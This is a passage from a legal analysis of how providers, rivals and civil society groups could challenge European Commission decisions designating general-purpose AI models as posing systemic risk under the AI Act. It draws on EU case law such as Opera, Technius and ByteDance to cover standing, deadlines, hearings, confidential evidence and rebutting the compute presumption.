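Suppose the Commission designates a language model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the compute threshold, because of its capabilities and reach. A legal software company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on court documents. The designation imposes no duties on the company, though it may lead to higher prices or new contract terms. Those would result from the provider's commercial choices, so the company would probably fail to show direct concern. It would also fail to show individual concern, because any company with access to the model could fine-tune it, just as anyone could import clementines in Plaumann.

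A company that heavily modifies the model has a better argument for standing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original model. In this example the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the Commission then designated the modified model separately, the modifier would be the addressee of that decision and would easily have standing to challenge it.

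The outcome is less clear if the Commission treats the modified model as covered by the original designation. The modifier could argue that the decision automatically gave it new duties. To show individual concern, it could try the closed-group test, under which a decision may single out people who belonged to a fixed and identifiable group when the institution adopted the decision. Companies that had completed such a large modification before the designation might form such a group. Companies that did so afterwards would not, because the group would still have been open at the time of the designation.

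A business customer that only uses the model, such as a bank with a chatbot for its staff, has almost no prospect of standing. The RWE and Uniper judgments show that the General Court gives little weight to economic harm shared by a whole class of companies. Article 89 of the AI Act gives companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems a right to complain to the AI Office about infringements. Taking part in a procedure can help a company show individual concern in other fields, but this right covers breaches of the Act, and a designation does not decide whether anyone has breached it.

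### Opera Norway v Commission

A rival would normally gain nothing from the annulment of a competitor's designation, and the courts dismiss actions that could not benefit the applicant. But a rival may well want to challenge a decision that spares a competitor from designation, as Opera Norway did in Opera Norway v Commission (Case T-357/24).

Microsoft told the Commission on 3 July 2023 that its web browser, Edge, met the DMA's numerical thresholds, but argued that Edge was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers. After a market investigation, the Commission agreed on 12 February 2024 and did not designate Microsoft for Edge. Opera, the Norwegian publisher of a competing browser, asked the General Court to annul that decision. A designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users on Windows computers a list of the main browsers and let them pick a default.

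Much of the October 2025 hearing concerned Opera's right to sue. *Opera's Edge dispute raises key question* (Comte, 2025) noted that the DMA gives third parties no official status, although the Commission relies on them for information. The Commission first argued that Opera had "not shown that the decision concerns it individually" (LexisNexis, *Opera v Commission at the EU General Court*, 2025). EU judges sometimes leave such an objection undecided when the action would fail anyway, but on 2 September 2026 the General Court ruled that the decision directly and individually concerned Opera, then dismissed the action on the merits (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

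PPC Land (2026) reports the court's reasons. The Commission had complained that during the investigation Opera at first refused to answer a questionnaire, then replied late and incompletely, and never said that Edge was an important gateway. The court agreed that the replies were thin but found them sufficient. The DMA gives competitors no right to take part unless the Commission approaches them, and there was no legal penalty for ignoring this questionnaire, so the Commission could not fault Opera for failing to volunteer more.

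The court also looked at Opera's place in the market. Opera's usage was only slightly below that of Edge, its browser was optimised for Windows, and a choice screen would have shown it to about as many users as it already had. Without the screen, Opera was liable to suffer a substantial adverse effect. Microsoft, which took part in the case on the Commission's side, argued that a choice screen would mainly benefit Google, because users who picked Opera, for instance, would get Google as their search engine. The court read this as an acknowledgement that Opera might have appeared on the screen, which helped Opera's case. Direct concern was easier to show, because the decision took effect without any further measure.

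Opera made a single plea on the merits, in four parts (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-357/24*, 2024). It objected to the Commission's reliance on Edge's low usage, its finding that Microsoft lacked control over the browser's technology, its treatment of Microsoft's wider product range, and its view that these points together rebutted the presumption. The court rejected all four parts.

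Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe in December 2022, compared with 59 percent for Chrome and 22 percent for Safari. Opera argued that this was an analysis of market shares, and that the DMA does not allow companies to rebut the presumption with arguments about market definition. The court replied that the Commission had not defined a market and could compare Edge with other browsers. Opera also pointed out that Edge was much stronger on Windows computers, but even there it had 20 to 30 percent of browsing time, while Chrome had 50 to 60 percent. The court accepted that new Windows users generally need Edge to download another browser, but Chrome and Firefox had both overcome that obstacle.

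The technological argument concerned Blink, the browser engine that turns a website's code into the page a user sees. Edge depends on Blink, which the Chromium project manages, and a Chromium administrator must approve every change that Microsoft proposes. Opera objected that Blink is open source, so Microsoft could alter its own copy. The court thought this unlikely, because Microsoft had given up its own engine to fix problems with how websites displayed. The Commission's explanation was brief, but the court found it adequate, partly because Opera builds its own browser on Blink and knew what depending on it involves.

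Microsoft's promotion of Edge did not change the result. The court accepted that Microsoft preinstalls Edge on Windows computers, has paid manufacturers to make it the default, and has shown messages discouraging users from downloading rival browsers. But Edge's usage on Windows had remained well below Chrome's.

Opera also argued that the Commission should have examined other factors, such as network effects and users' switching costs. The court held that, under the DMA, those factors are only for companies below the numerical thresholds. The Commission still had to investigate carefully and impartially, and could not rely only on what Microsoft submitted. It met this duty by questioning competitors, business users and website owners, fewer than a third of whom regarded Edge as important or crucial.

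The court ordered Opera to pay the costs of both the Commission and Microsoft. Opera could appeal on points of law until about mid-November 2026. Public reports do not make clear whether anyone appealed, so the ruling on standing may not be final.

### What the Opera ruling offers a rival AI company

The closest equivalent under the AI Act would be a decision that accepts a competitor's rebuttal and so frees a model above the compute threshold from the systemic-risk duties. A rival could rely on Opera to argue that it did not need a formal role in the procedure, and that having participated little should not count against it. It could also distinguish its case from those of RWE and Uniper, because accepting a rebuttal benefits one identifiable company. Burelli explains that the General Court refused to treat the two suppliers like competitors in State aid and merger cases because they had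 not shown that the price cap gave any of their competitors an advantage.

A rival would struggle to show that it lost enough to have standing. Designating Edge would have put Opera's name in front of Edge users, but the AI Act's extra duties concern testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, and none of them gives a competitor access to customers. The rival would have to show that avoiding the costs of these duties gave the other company a substantial advantage over it in particular, and not merely over every developer that must comply. Only a company that competes closely with the exempted model has a realistic chance, and even its action seems more likely than not to fail on standing.

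Medicines law is somewhat encouraging for competitors, who often challenge each other's authorisations. Chambers' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* describes a series of cases about Tecfidera, a Biogen drug. Biogen sued over the authorisation of generic versions, and generic manufacturers sued over a decision that gave Biogen an extra year of market protection. But in those cases, one company's authorisation or protection period directly determined what the other could sell.

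### Civil society groups and individuals

A group that campaigns for safer AI would find it very hard to challenge a Commission decision in its own name. In the case Chambers is named after, the Commission had refused to renew the authorisation of a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Mothers of children with the disease formed an association one day later and sued. The General Court recognised three situations in which an association can have standing: a law gives it procedural rights, it represents members who could sue themselves, or the decision affects its own interests, such as its position as a negotiator. None applied, so the court dismissed the action as inadmissible.

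An AI safety group would probably fail for the same reasons. The AI Act gives it no formal role in classifying models, and its members would have no more standing than the rest of the public. An industry association would have a better chance if the designated provider were a member and could bring its own case, but then the association's action would add little.

Courts have not made exceptions for issues of great public importance. The General Court found that an association lacked standing to challenge the end of EU monitoring of a member state's judicial reforms and fight against corruption (Fukai Sanchez, Castro and colleagues, 2026). The Court of Justice likewise dismissed the two best-known climate cases, Carvalho and Sabo, under the Plaumann test (*The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*). Private individuals who challenged the authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines also failed.

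An individual who wants the Commission to designate a model may also have no decision to annul. Requesting a designation and challenging the Commission's refusal would not help, because the designation would be addressed to the provider and would not concern the requester individually. Husovec's *Statement in Intervention*, a submission to the General Court, describes the action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU as the public's only, very limited means of seeking a designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). That action is even less useful under the AI Act, where designation is optional.

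### Joining someone else's case

People who cannot bring a case can sometimes intervene, or join a pending case in support of one side. Member states and EU institutions may do so automatically. Others must show an interest in the result and normally have six weeks to apply after the Official Journal announces the action. This test is separate from standing and easier to meet. In the muscular dystrophy case, the association pointed out that the General Court had let a patient group intervene in another dispute about a medicine. The court answered that this did not establish a right to sue.

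Third parties often intervene in designation cases. According to the General Court, the interveners in Apple's challenges under the DMA included Germany and the Coalition for App Fairness, an industry group based in Washington. Civil society groups can also intervene. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, did so in support of the Commission when Technius, the operator of the adult streaming site Stripchat, challenged its designation under the DSA.

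In ARTICLE 19's submission, Husovec argued that the Commission had accepted Technius's traffic data and had rightly rejected only a discount for visitors who leave the site quickly. Technius also claimed that Stripchat did not pose the systemic risks the law was meant to address. Husovec replied that designation depends only on the number of users, while the severity of the risks affects what the service must do afterwards. Husovec also described such risks on adult sites, including sexual images shared without consent and the use of such material to silence female journalists.

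An AI safety group could play a similar role if a provider challenged a designation, for example by submitting evidence about what the model can do. As an intervener, it could only support or oppose what the main parties ask for, and its role would end if the provider withdrew the action.

### The deadline

The sixth paragraph of Article 263 TFEU gives an applicant two months to bring its case. For the provider, the period starts when the Commission notifies it of the decision. The General Court's rules of procedure add ten days "on account of distance", wherever the applicant is based. If the last day is a Saturday, a Sunday or an official holiday of the court, the period runs to the end of the next working day.

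Suppose the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4) and notifies the provider on the same day, Tuesday 12 January 2027. The two months end on 12 March, and the ten extra days make Monday 22 March the last day to file. The provider cannot ask the Commission to reassess the model until 12 July, 16 weeks after that deadline. A provider that waits for reassessment before suing will therefore be too late to challenge the original decision.

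Letters to the Commission and talks with the AI Office do not suspend the time limit. Judges enforce it even if the Commission does not raise it, and they excuse lateness only in rare cases, such as force majeure. Choosing the wrong procedure can also cause an applicant to miss the deadline. RWE and Uniper first took their complaint to the energy agency's board of appeal, which had no power to hear it. By the time they asked the General Court to annul the agency's original decision, the deadline had passed. Burelli considers the error excusable and criticises the outcome.

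The application must also contain the provider's legal arguments, because the court will generally not accept new ones later. Opera, for example, first questioned the reliability of the Commission's browser statistics in its reply to Microsoft's submission. The court rejected the complaint as too late, although it added that the complaint would have failed anyway. An AI provider therefore has ten weeks to decide whether to sue and to identify every technical finding it disputes. It would be sensible to start gathering evidence while the Commission is still considering the designation.

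For an outsider, the deadline runs from publication of the decision or, if it is not published, from the day the outsider learns of it. Opera filed on 11 July 2024, almost five months after the date of the decision on Edge, and the court still heard the case. A rival AI company might find out even later, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not its decisions to accept rebuttals. Once the rival learns of such a decision, it should ask for the text promptly, because the courts do not let applicants extend the deadline by waiting to request it.

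### The TWD rule

A provider that misses the deadline might hope to challenge the designation later in a national court. National judges cannot declare an EU act invalid, but they can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Two tobacco companies took this indirect route against the heated tobacco rules in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *PJ Carroll Company and Nicoventures Trading v. Ireland* (2025). They sued in Ireland, and the Irish court referred the question. Both companies were also among the applicants in the direct action in Luxembourg.

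In 1994, the Court of Justice barred some applicants from this route in TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf (Case C-188/92). The Commission had found that State aid to TWD, a German textile company, was unlawful and that Germany had to recover it. The German government sent TWD a copy of the decision and told it that it could sue, but TWD did not do so before the deadline. When the German authorities withdrew the aid, TWD argued in a German court that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court held that a company that could without any doubt have brought an action for annulment, but did not, cannot later contest the decision in a national court, because that would let it avoid the deadline.

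The rule would apply to a designated AI provider because, as the addressee, it clearly has standing. National authorities do not enforce the systemic-risk duties, but the designation could still matter in a private lawsuit. For example, a business customer might claim that the provider had broken a contractual promise to comply with the AI Act by neglecting its Article 55 duties. If the provider had not challenged the designation in time, it could not argue in its defence that the Commission should never have designated the model.

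The TWD rule, however, would not prevent the customer from questioning the designation in a national case, because the customer's own right to sue in Luxembourg was doubtful at best. The same goes for a company that had lightly fine-tuned the model. Each would still need a genuine dispute whose outcome depended on the designation, and a national judge willing to refer the question.

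## What must the Commission do before it designates a model?

Before designating a model, the Commission must examine the evidence carefully and impartially, give the provider a chance to comment, and state its reasons. Article 52 of the AI Act does not provide for a hearing before a designation, but the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires one whenever the Commission intends to take a decision against a particular company. A provider can win on a procedural fault without proving that the Commission misjudged its model, but it usually has to show that the Commission might have decided differently without the fault.

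### The duties and where they come from

Article 41 of the Charter guarantees a right to good administration. Everyone, including a company, has the right to be heard "before any individual measure which would affect him or her adversely is taken". They may also see their own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy, and the administration must give reasons for its decisions. Article 296 TFEU separately requires reasons for every EU legal act. The duty to examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially comes mainly from case law.

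The Court of Justice applied these duties together in Technische Universität München (Case C-269/90), decided in 1991. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and sought an exemption from customs duty, which EU law allowed only if no European manufacturer made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission consulted a group of experts, concluded that a Philips model was equivalent, and refused the exemption. The Court declared the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary knowledge of the fields in which the university worked, the university had no opportunity to put its case to them, and the Commission did not properly explain why the two instruments were equivalent. The Court held that these duties are even more important when an institution has wide discretion over complex technical questions.

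Article 52(4) of the AI Act raises a similar question, because the Commission must decide whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission now has a scientific panel to advise it, so it is less likely to lack expertise than it was in 1991. But a designation based on biological risks, for example, would be vulnerable if nobody who assessed the evidence knew the biology.

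### Does Article 94 require a hearing?

Article 33(4) of the Digital Services Act gives a company ten working days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission designates its platform using information other than the user numbers the company published. Article 52 of the AI Act has no equivalent. A provider can send arguments with its notification, but a provider whose model is below the compute threshold has nothing to notify, so it might first learn of the Commission's concerns from the designation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) guarantees at least 21 days for comments before a fine, but it does not cover designations.

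Article 94 of the AI Act may fill the gap. It applies Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking the safety of products on the market, to providers of general-purpose AI models with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis"). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order, and tell the company what remedies it has. Before acting, the authority must give the company an appropriate period of at least 10 working days in which to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

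No court has decided whether Article 94 covers designations. The wording suggests that it does, because it protects providers of general-purpose models without limiting that protection to certain decisions, and Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order". Article 94 is also in the same part of the AI Act as the rules on alerts from the scientific panel, which can lead directly to a designation. EU judges interpret legislation in the light of the Charter where the wording permits, which also favours a hearing.

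The Commission could answer that this part of the Act is about supervision and enforcement, while the power to designate is in Chapter V. Market surveillance authorities typically order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product, and a designation does none of these things. The legislature wrote a hearing into the DSA's designation procedure and into Article 101 of the AI Act, on fines, but left one out of Article 52. Article 94 also applies "without prejudice to more specific procedural rights" in the Act. The Commission could argue that Article 52 already contains those rights, since providers can submit arguments with a notification and later ask for reassessment.

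That last argument is weak. A provider below the threshold has no notification to attach arguments to, and requesting reassessment six months after designation does not replace a hearing beforehand. The Commission has a better argument in the location of Article 94, but the enforcement powers in that part of the Act exist to give effect to Chapter V. A court would more likely than not apply Article 94 to designations.

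Even if no procedural rule gave the provider a right to be heard, it could still rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In Lisrestal (Case C-32/95 P), the Commission had cut EU funding for training courses run by several Portuguese companies and demanded part of the money back. It had dealt only with the Portuguese authorities, without hearing the companies. The Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the decision was unlawful, because a person facing an adverse measure has a right to be heard even if no procedural rule provides for it.

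Article 94 would add a fixed minimum of ten working days. Under the Charter alone, the Commission must allow a reasonable time, and the two sides could argue about what was reasonable. The Commission may have to allow longer than the minimum, since Article 18 requires an "appropriate" period. A provider that received several hundred pages of test results could plausibly say that two weeks was too short, and it should ask for an extension at the time.

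A provider whose rebuttal the Commission rejects gains less from the right to be heard, because it has already put its case in writing. EU courts do not normally require an institution to let a company comment again on the conclusions the institution draws from the company's own submission. This changes if the Commission relies on new evidence, such as an AI Office test or a competitor's data.

The Court of Justice is considering a related issue under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, notified the Commission that it met the DMA's thresholds but argued that it should not be designated. The Commission rejected its arguments, and the General Court upheld the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that one of the two main issues at the appeal hearing was whether the Commission had infringed ByteDance's right to be heard when it dealt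 with the notification. In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. The judgment could clarify how much of a hearing a company can expect when its own notification starts the designation procedure.

### What the provider has to prove

A failure to hear the provider leads to annulment only if the procedure might otherwise have had a different result. The leading example is Foshan Shunde (Case C-141/08 P), which concerned EU anti-dumping duties on ironing boards. Late in the investigation, the Commission changed its position on how to treat a Chinese manufacturer, and it sent its proposal to the Council before the company's minimum ten-day period for comments had ended. The General Court thought that this had made no difference, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 2009 and annulled the duties for that company. It held that the company had to prove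 only that it could have defended itself better, not that the decision would have been different.

An AI provider would therefore have to set out in its application what it would have told the Commission, and would probably lose if it complained only that nobody had asked for its views. It might explain that the benchmark questions were in the model's training data, so the score exaggerated the model's abilities, or that the evaluators had given the model tools that no customer can use.

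In competition cases about access to the file, the EU courts distinguish between two kinds of undisclosed document. If the Commission relied on the document, the courts disregard it and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the decision. If the document would have helped the company, the company need only show that it could have used it in its defence. The Court of Justice set out this approach in Aalborg Portland (Case C-204/00 P), in which cement producers contested cartel fines. The same approach would make sense for designations. For instance, an AI Office test on which the model did badly would be a document of the second kind, because it would help the provider argue against designation.

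Outside competition law, an institution often has to give a company access to its file only if the company asks. A provider should therefore request access in writing as soon as it learns that the Commission is considering a designation.

Inadequate reasons are easier to use as a ground for annulment, because the provider does not normally have to show that better reasons would have made a difference. Judges can also raise this fault themselves. The decision must explain the Commission's thinking clearly enough for the provider to decide whether to sue and for the court to review the decision, but it need not discuss every fact and argument. The Commission cannot supply missing reasons for the first time in court. A clear explanation that rests on a mistake still satisfies Article 296, so the provider must challenge the mistake in a separate plea.

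### Technius v Commission

The General Court addressed several of these duties on 14 October 2026 in Technius v Commission (Case T-134/24). Technius, based in Cyprus, runs the adult streaming site Stripchat. The Commission designated the site as a very large online platform under the DSA on 20 December 2023, and Technius sued on 29 February 2024.

The main dispute was whether the site passed the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users. Technius counted 31.8 million, while the Commission counted about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* (2026). The Commission believed the company had artificially lowered its figure by removing "bounce" visits, in which people leave the site almost at once.

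Technius made six pleas. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Technius v Commission* (2024), a summary of the application, the first alleged a breach of the DSA and of the principle of sound administration. Technius alleged that the Commission had used its own estimates, based on third-party data that were obviously wrong. In one member state, the estimated number of Stripchat users exceeded the entire population. Technius argued that the Commission had ignored such warning signs and so failed to examine the facts carefully and impartially.

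The company's pleas on equal treatment and legal certainty also centred on the user count. It claimed that the Commission had chosen figures from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, whereas Husovec maintained that the traffic data were the company's own. The difference matters for the right to be heard, because a company has much more reason to ask to comment on a third party's data than on its own, which can hardly surprise it.

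The court dismissed the action and accepted the Commission's method of counting. The judgment's official keywords, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), show that the case also covered the duty to give reasons, good administration and the right to be heard under Article 41(2) of the Charter. Germany, the European Parliament, the Council and ARTICLE 19 supported the Commission. Technius could appeal on points of law. The General Court had already rejected Zalando's and Amazon's challenges to their DSA designations, and Peers reports that both companies have appealed.

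The result suggests that the Commission may rely on an estimate, and need not use the company's preferred way of counting, as long as its method is sound. It also shows how hard it is to overturn a designation that depends on one number. Technius had to show an error large enough to bring the figure from 62 million to below 45 million, a reduction of more than a quarter. Smaller errors would have left the site above the threshold, so a hearing about them could not have changed the outcome.

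Providers may be better placed under the AI Act, because a designation under Article 52(4) does not depend on one number. If the Commission relied on autonomy, benchmark results and the number of business users together, it would struggle to prove that it would have reached the same conclusion without one of them. A provider could then more easily show that a hearing might have changed the result. The Commission can reduce this risk by stating in the decision that one finding is enough by itself, if that is true.

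Technius's argument that Stripchat posed no systemic risks would also carry more weight under the AI Act. The DSA does not let regulators exempt a platform above the user threshold because it poses no systemic risks, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice* (2025). An AI provider can make the argument in a rebuttal, so the Commission has to consider it and, if it disagrees, explain why.

### Why the case outlived the designation

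The Commission withdrew Stripchat's designation in 2025, while the case was pending, but Technius continued. At the hearing on 13 November 2025, it argued that new user data showed the site should never have been designated (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). EU courts can close a case without a ruling if the applicant has nothing left to gain from it. According to the judgment's keywords, the General Court found that Technius still had an interest in the case and did not close it.

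Established case law offers a likely explanation. Withdrawing a designation ends it for the future, whereas an annulment removes it from the start. Until the withdrawal, Stripchat had duties that smaller platforms do not have, and the Commission was investigating the site under the DSA at the time of the hearing. Technius therefore still stood to gain from an annulment, because the Commission could then not have relied on those duties even for the earlier period. The General Court had also annulled Facebook Marketplace's DMA designation in June 2026, a year after the Commission had withdrawn it (Desmarais and Hajdari (2026), in *EU court partially sides with Meta*).

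An AI provider could be in the same position. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January 2027 and, after a reassessment, ends the designation in September. The provider could still have breached Article 55 in the months between, so it would probably keep its interest in having the court annul the designation. If the Commission instead withdrew its decision with effect from January, the provider would have much less to gain, and the court might close the case.

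Judges look at the facts as they stood when the Commission decided, so user data from 2025 could help Technius only if they were evidence of the number of users in 2023. Likewise, a poor benchmark result from late 2027 would help a designated model's provider only if it were also evidence of the model's position when the Commission designated it.

### Designations based on confidential tests or an alert

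Much of the evidence for an AI designation is likely to be confidential. Suppose the scientific panel sends an alert about a language model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the compute threshold, because it can find and exploit software flaws almost unaided. The AI Office tests the model, compares it with three larger models from other companies, and proposes a designation under Article 52(4). The provider wants to check the results, but the test questions could help criminals, and the other companies' results may be business secrets.

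In Commission and others v Kadi (Case C-584/10 P), a 2013 judgment on sanctions, the Court of Justice held that an authority may withhold information from the person concerned for overriding reasons of security, but that the judges must be able to see it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. They may accept a summary for the person, and they can give the evidence less weight if the person could not answer it. If the authority refuses to show the judges the evidence, they decide without it.

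The table applies these principles to the example. It is an estimate of what a court would expect, since no court has yet ruled on access to the file under the AI Act.

| Evidence | What the provider should see | What the Commission could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the AI Office | The version tested, the kinds of task, the tools and settings used, the scores and how the AI Office graded them | Individual questions, above all dangerous ones |
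| Comparison with other models | Its own result and the range of the other results | Rivals' exact scores and technical details |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The facts and reasons in the alert | Drafts and discussions among panel members |
| Estimates of compute or users | The figure, the method and the type of source | The name of a confidential source |

The Commission would have a further reason to keep test questions secret, because a provider that knew them could train its model on them and make future tests worthless. But a provider may not be able to spot a grading mistake from the scores alone. The Commission could show the questions only to outside lawyers and technical experts who promise not to pass them on, as the rules on fines allow.

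Article 90 of the AI Act requires the panel to describe the relevant facts and its reasons in the alert. If the Commission bases a designation on them, the provider needs to know them in order to reply. The Commission might want to treat the alert as an internal document, and the rules on fines do keep the panel's internal documents out of the file, but an alert is different from a draft or an email between members. The Commission must also check the alert for itself. If it adopted the panel's conclusion without looking at the evidence behind it, the provider could argue that the Commission had not examined the matter carefully.

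The Commission's reasons would clearly be inadequate if its decision only repeated the criteria in Annex XIII and referred to the alert, because that would not tell the provider why its model belongs in the class. A benchmark score would also be inadequate without some indication of how the most advanced models scored, because the legal test is equivalence. If the Commission relied on 14,000 business users, it would have to explain why that reach gives the model an impact equivalent to that of the largest models.

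In Kadi, the Court accepted most of the stated reasons as detailed enough. It rejected an allegation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, because the allegation did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. A statement that a model "could assist cyberattacks" would be similarly weak if it did not specify the kinds of attack, the amount of human help involved, and the evidence.

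How fully the Commission must explain its decision also depends on the context. An institution can be brief when it follows an established practice, but it must explain more when it goes noticeably further than before. The first designations under Article 52(4) will have no earlier decisions to build on. But judges also consider what the company already knows. In Opera's case about the Edge browser, the General Court accepted a short explanation partly because Opera was familiar with the technology. A provider that has seen the draft findings and discussed them with the AI Office will find it harder to complain of brief reasons than one that first learned of the Commission's case from the decision.

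## What must a company show to rebut the presumption?

A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can leave the systemic-risk class only by persuading the Commission that its model is an exception. The provider's best argument is that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, and it needs test results to support this. It is unsettled how convincing the evidence must be. The Commission has borrowed a demanding standard from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but the AI Act's wording differs in ways that could help a provider in court.

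### The wording of Article 52

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement to have high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider would have to concede that its model rivals the most advanced models and then explain why it still presents no systemic risks.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reads the provision more generously, also letting a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. This makes sense because systemic risks are by definition specific to such capabilities, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

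The words "specific characteristics" require evidence about the particular model, so a general complaint that computing power measures capability poorly would not be enough. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislature expected few rebuttals to succeed. But the compute threshold has stayed the same while the most advanced models have improved, so a model just above the threshold is now less likely to be one of the most advanced. A provider could argue that "exceptionally" only describes what the legislature expected and does not raise the standard of proof.

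Article 52(3) confirms that the burden of proof is on the provider, so the provider loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Commission rejects the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks.

### The evidence the Commission will accept

In its guidelines, the Commission asks for whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities when it notifies the Commission. This includes benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. A provider can base a forecast on a scaling analysis, which predicts a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, the tools it is expected to use, and how much text it can handle at once.

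The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has an easier case than one whose model used 3 × 10²⁶.

Safety measures do not count towards rebutting the presumption. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risks they address, so the provider should use them to comply with Article 55, not to avoid it. However, it can be hard to distinguish a safeguard from a characteristic of the model. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses is clearly a safeguard. But if the provider removed the relevant biology from the training data, the model may never have acquired the capability, and the guidelines list data curation among the facts that can affect capabilities.

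The Commission promises to send the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file before rejecting a rebuttal. The provider can then correct mistakes in the Commission's reading of its evidence.

A rebuttal does not suspend the extra duties under Article 55, so a provider that ignores them while it waits for a decision could be in breach for that period even if its rebuttal succeeds.

### ByteDance v Commission

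Article 3(5) DMA also requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and contains the word "exceptionally". If a company's arguments "manifestly" call its presumed gatekeeper status into question, the Commission may open a market investigation. Otherwise it can reject them immediately.

The General Court first interpreted this test in ByteDance v Commission (Case T-1077/23), decided on 17 July 2024 under an expedited procedure. ByteDance argued that it had no ecosystem of connected services, that many TikTok users also used other platforms, that TikTok was small compared with other social networks, and that its advertisers engaged little with it (Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024)). It also complained that the Commission had wrongly excluded qualitative evidence and set too high a standard of proof (Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*). ByteDance thought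 "doubts" about its gatekeeper status should be enough for an investigation (LexBlog).

The court required a company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, not merely to raise doubts about it. The company's arguments must relate directly to the thresholds, but it can use kinds of evidence that the DMA does not list.

The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger to Meta and Alphabet in 2018. But TikTok had since reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram by number of EU users, even though both rivals had launched competing video services (Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*). The Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but these did not affect the lawfulness of the designation, and the court dismissed the action.

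ByteDance appealed (Case C-627/24 P), and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026. It was the first gatekeeper case to reach that court, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission answered that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok (Foo, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, 2026).

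Advocate General Biondi, who advised the Court in October to dismiss the appeal, would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard. He explained that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). He called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. He also thought that the Commission must open an investigation if a company's arguments meet the standard, although the DMA says that it "may". The company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification. The Court asked for his opinion on only part of the appeal and does not have to follow it, and it has not yet given judgment.

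### Where the comparison with the DMA fails

The two laws use similar words for different procedures.

| | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Revenue or market value, and user numbers | Training compute |
| Reason for an exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the Commission's guidelines |
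| If the arguments are strong enough | Market investigation, then a decision | The Commission accepts them |
| Extra duties | Within six months of the service being listed | As soon as the model meets the condition |

A provider's clearest argument is that the Commission has added a condition that the legislature left out of Article 52 of the AI Act. The General Court based the high standard in ByteDance on both "exceptionally" and "manifestly", but Article 52 contains only "exceptionally". The Commission nevertheless asks in its guidelines whether a provider's arguments manifestly call into question the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

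The Commission could reply that its guidelines are lenient, because Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. A court would probably apply a standard close to the DMA's, because the Commission has already adopted that standard for AI models and the case law provides a formula the court could use.

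Under the DMA, the Commission can reject weak arguments quickly and investigate stronger ones for several months, as it did with Apple's iMessage. The AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so the Commission must settle the question when it decides on the rebuttal. Because it has no statutory deadline for that decision, it would find it hard to blame a superficial assessment on lack of time.

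AI providers can also obtain more direct evidence than platforms. A provider that doubts whether its model matches the most capable models can run them all on the same tests, at least once it has trained its own. Deciding whether a messaging service is an important gateway to consumers requires a judgement about a whole market.

### Meta v Commission: Messenger

The General Court applied the ByteDance standard in Meta v Commission (Case T-1078/23, 3 June 2026). The Commission had designated Meta in September 2023 and listed Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace (Facebook's classified ads section) as separate services. It had rejected Meta's rebuttals for Messenger and Marketplace without a market investigation. The court upheld the decision for Messenger and annulled it for Marketplace.

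The court rejected Meta's main argument that Messenger is only the chat function of Facebook. Most users open Messenger through its own mobile app, it works even if they have deactivated their Facebook account, and Meta's financial reports list it alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

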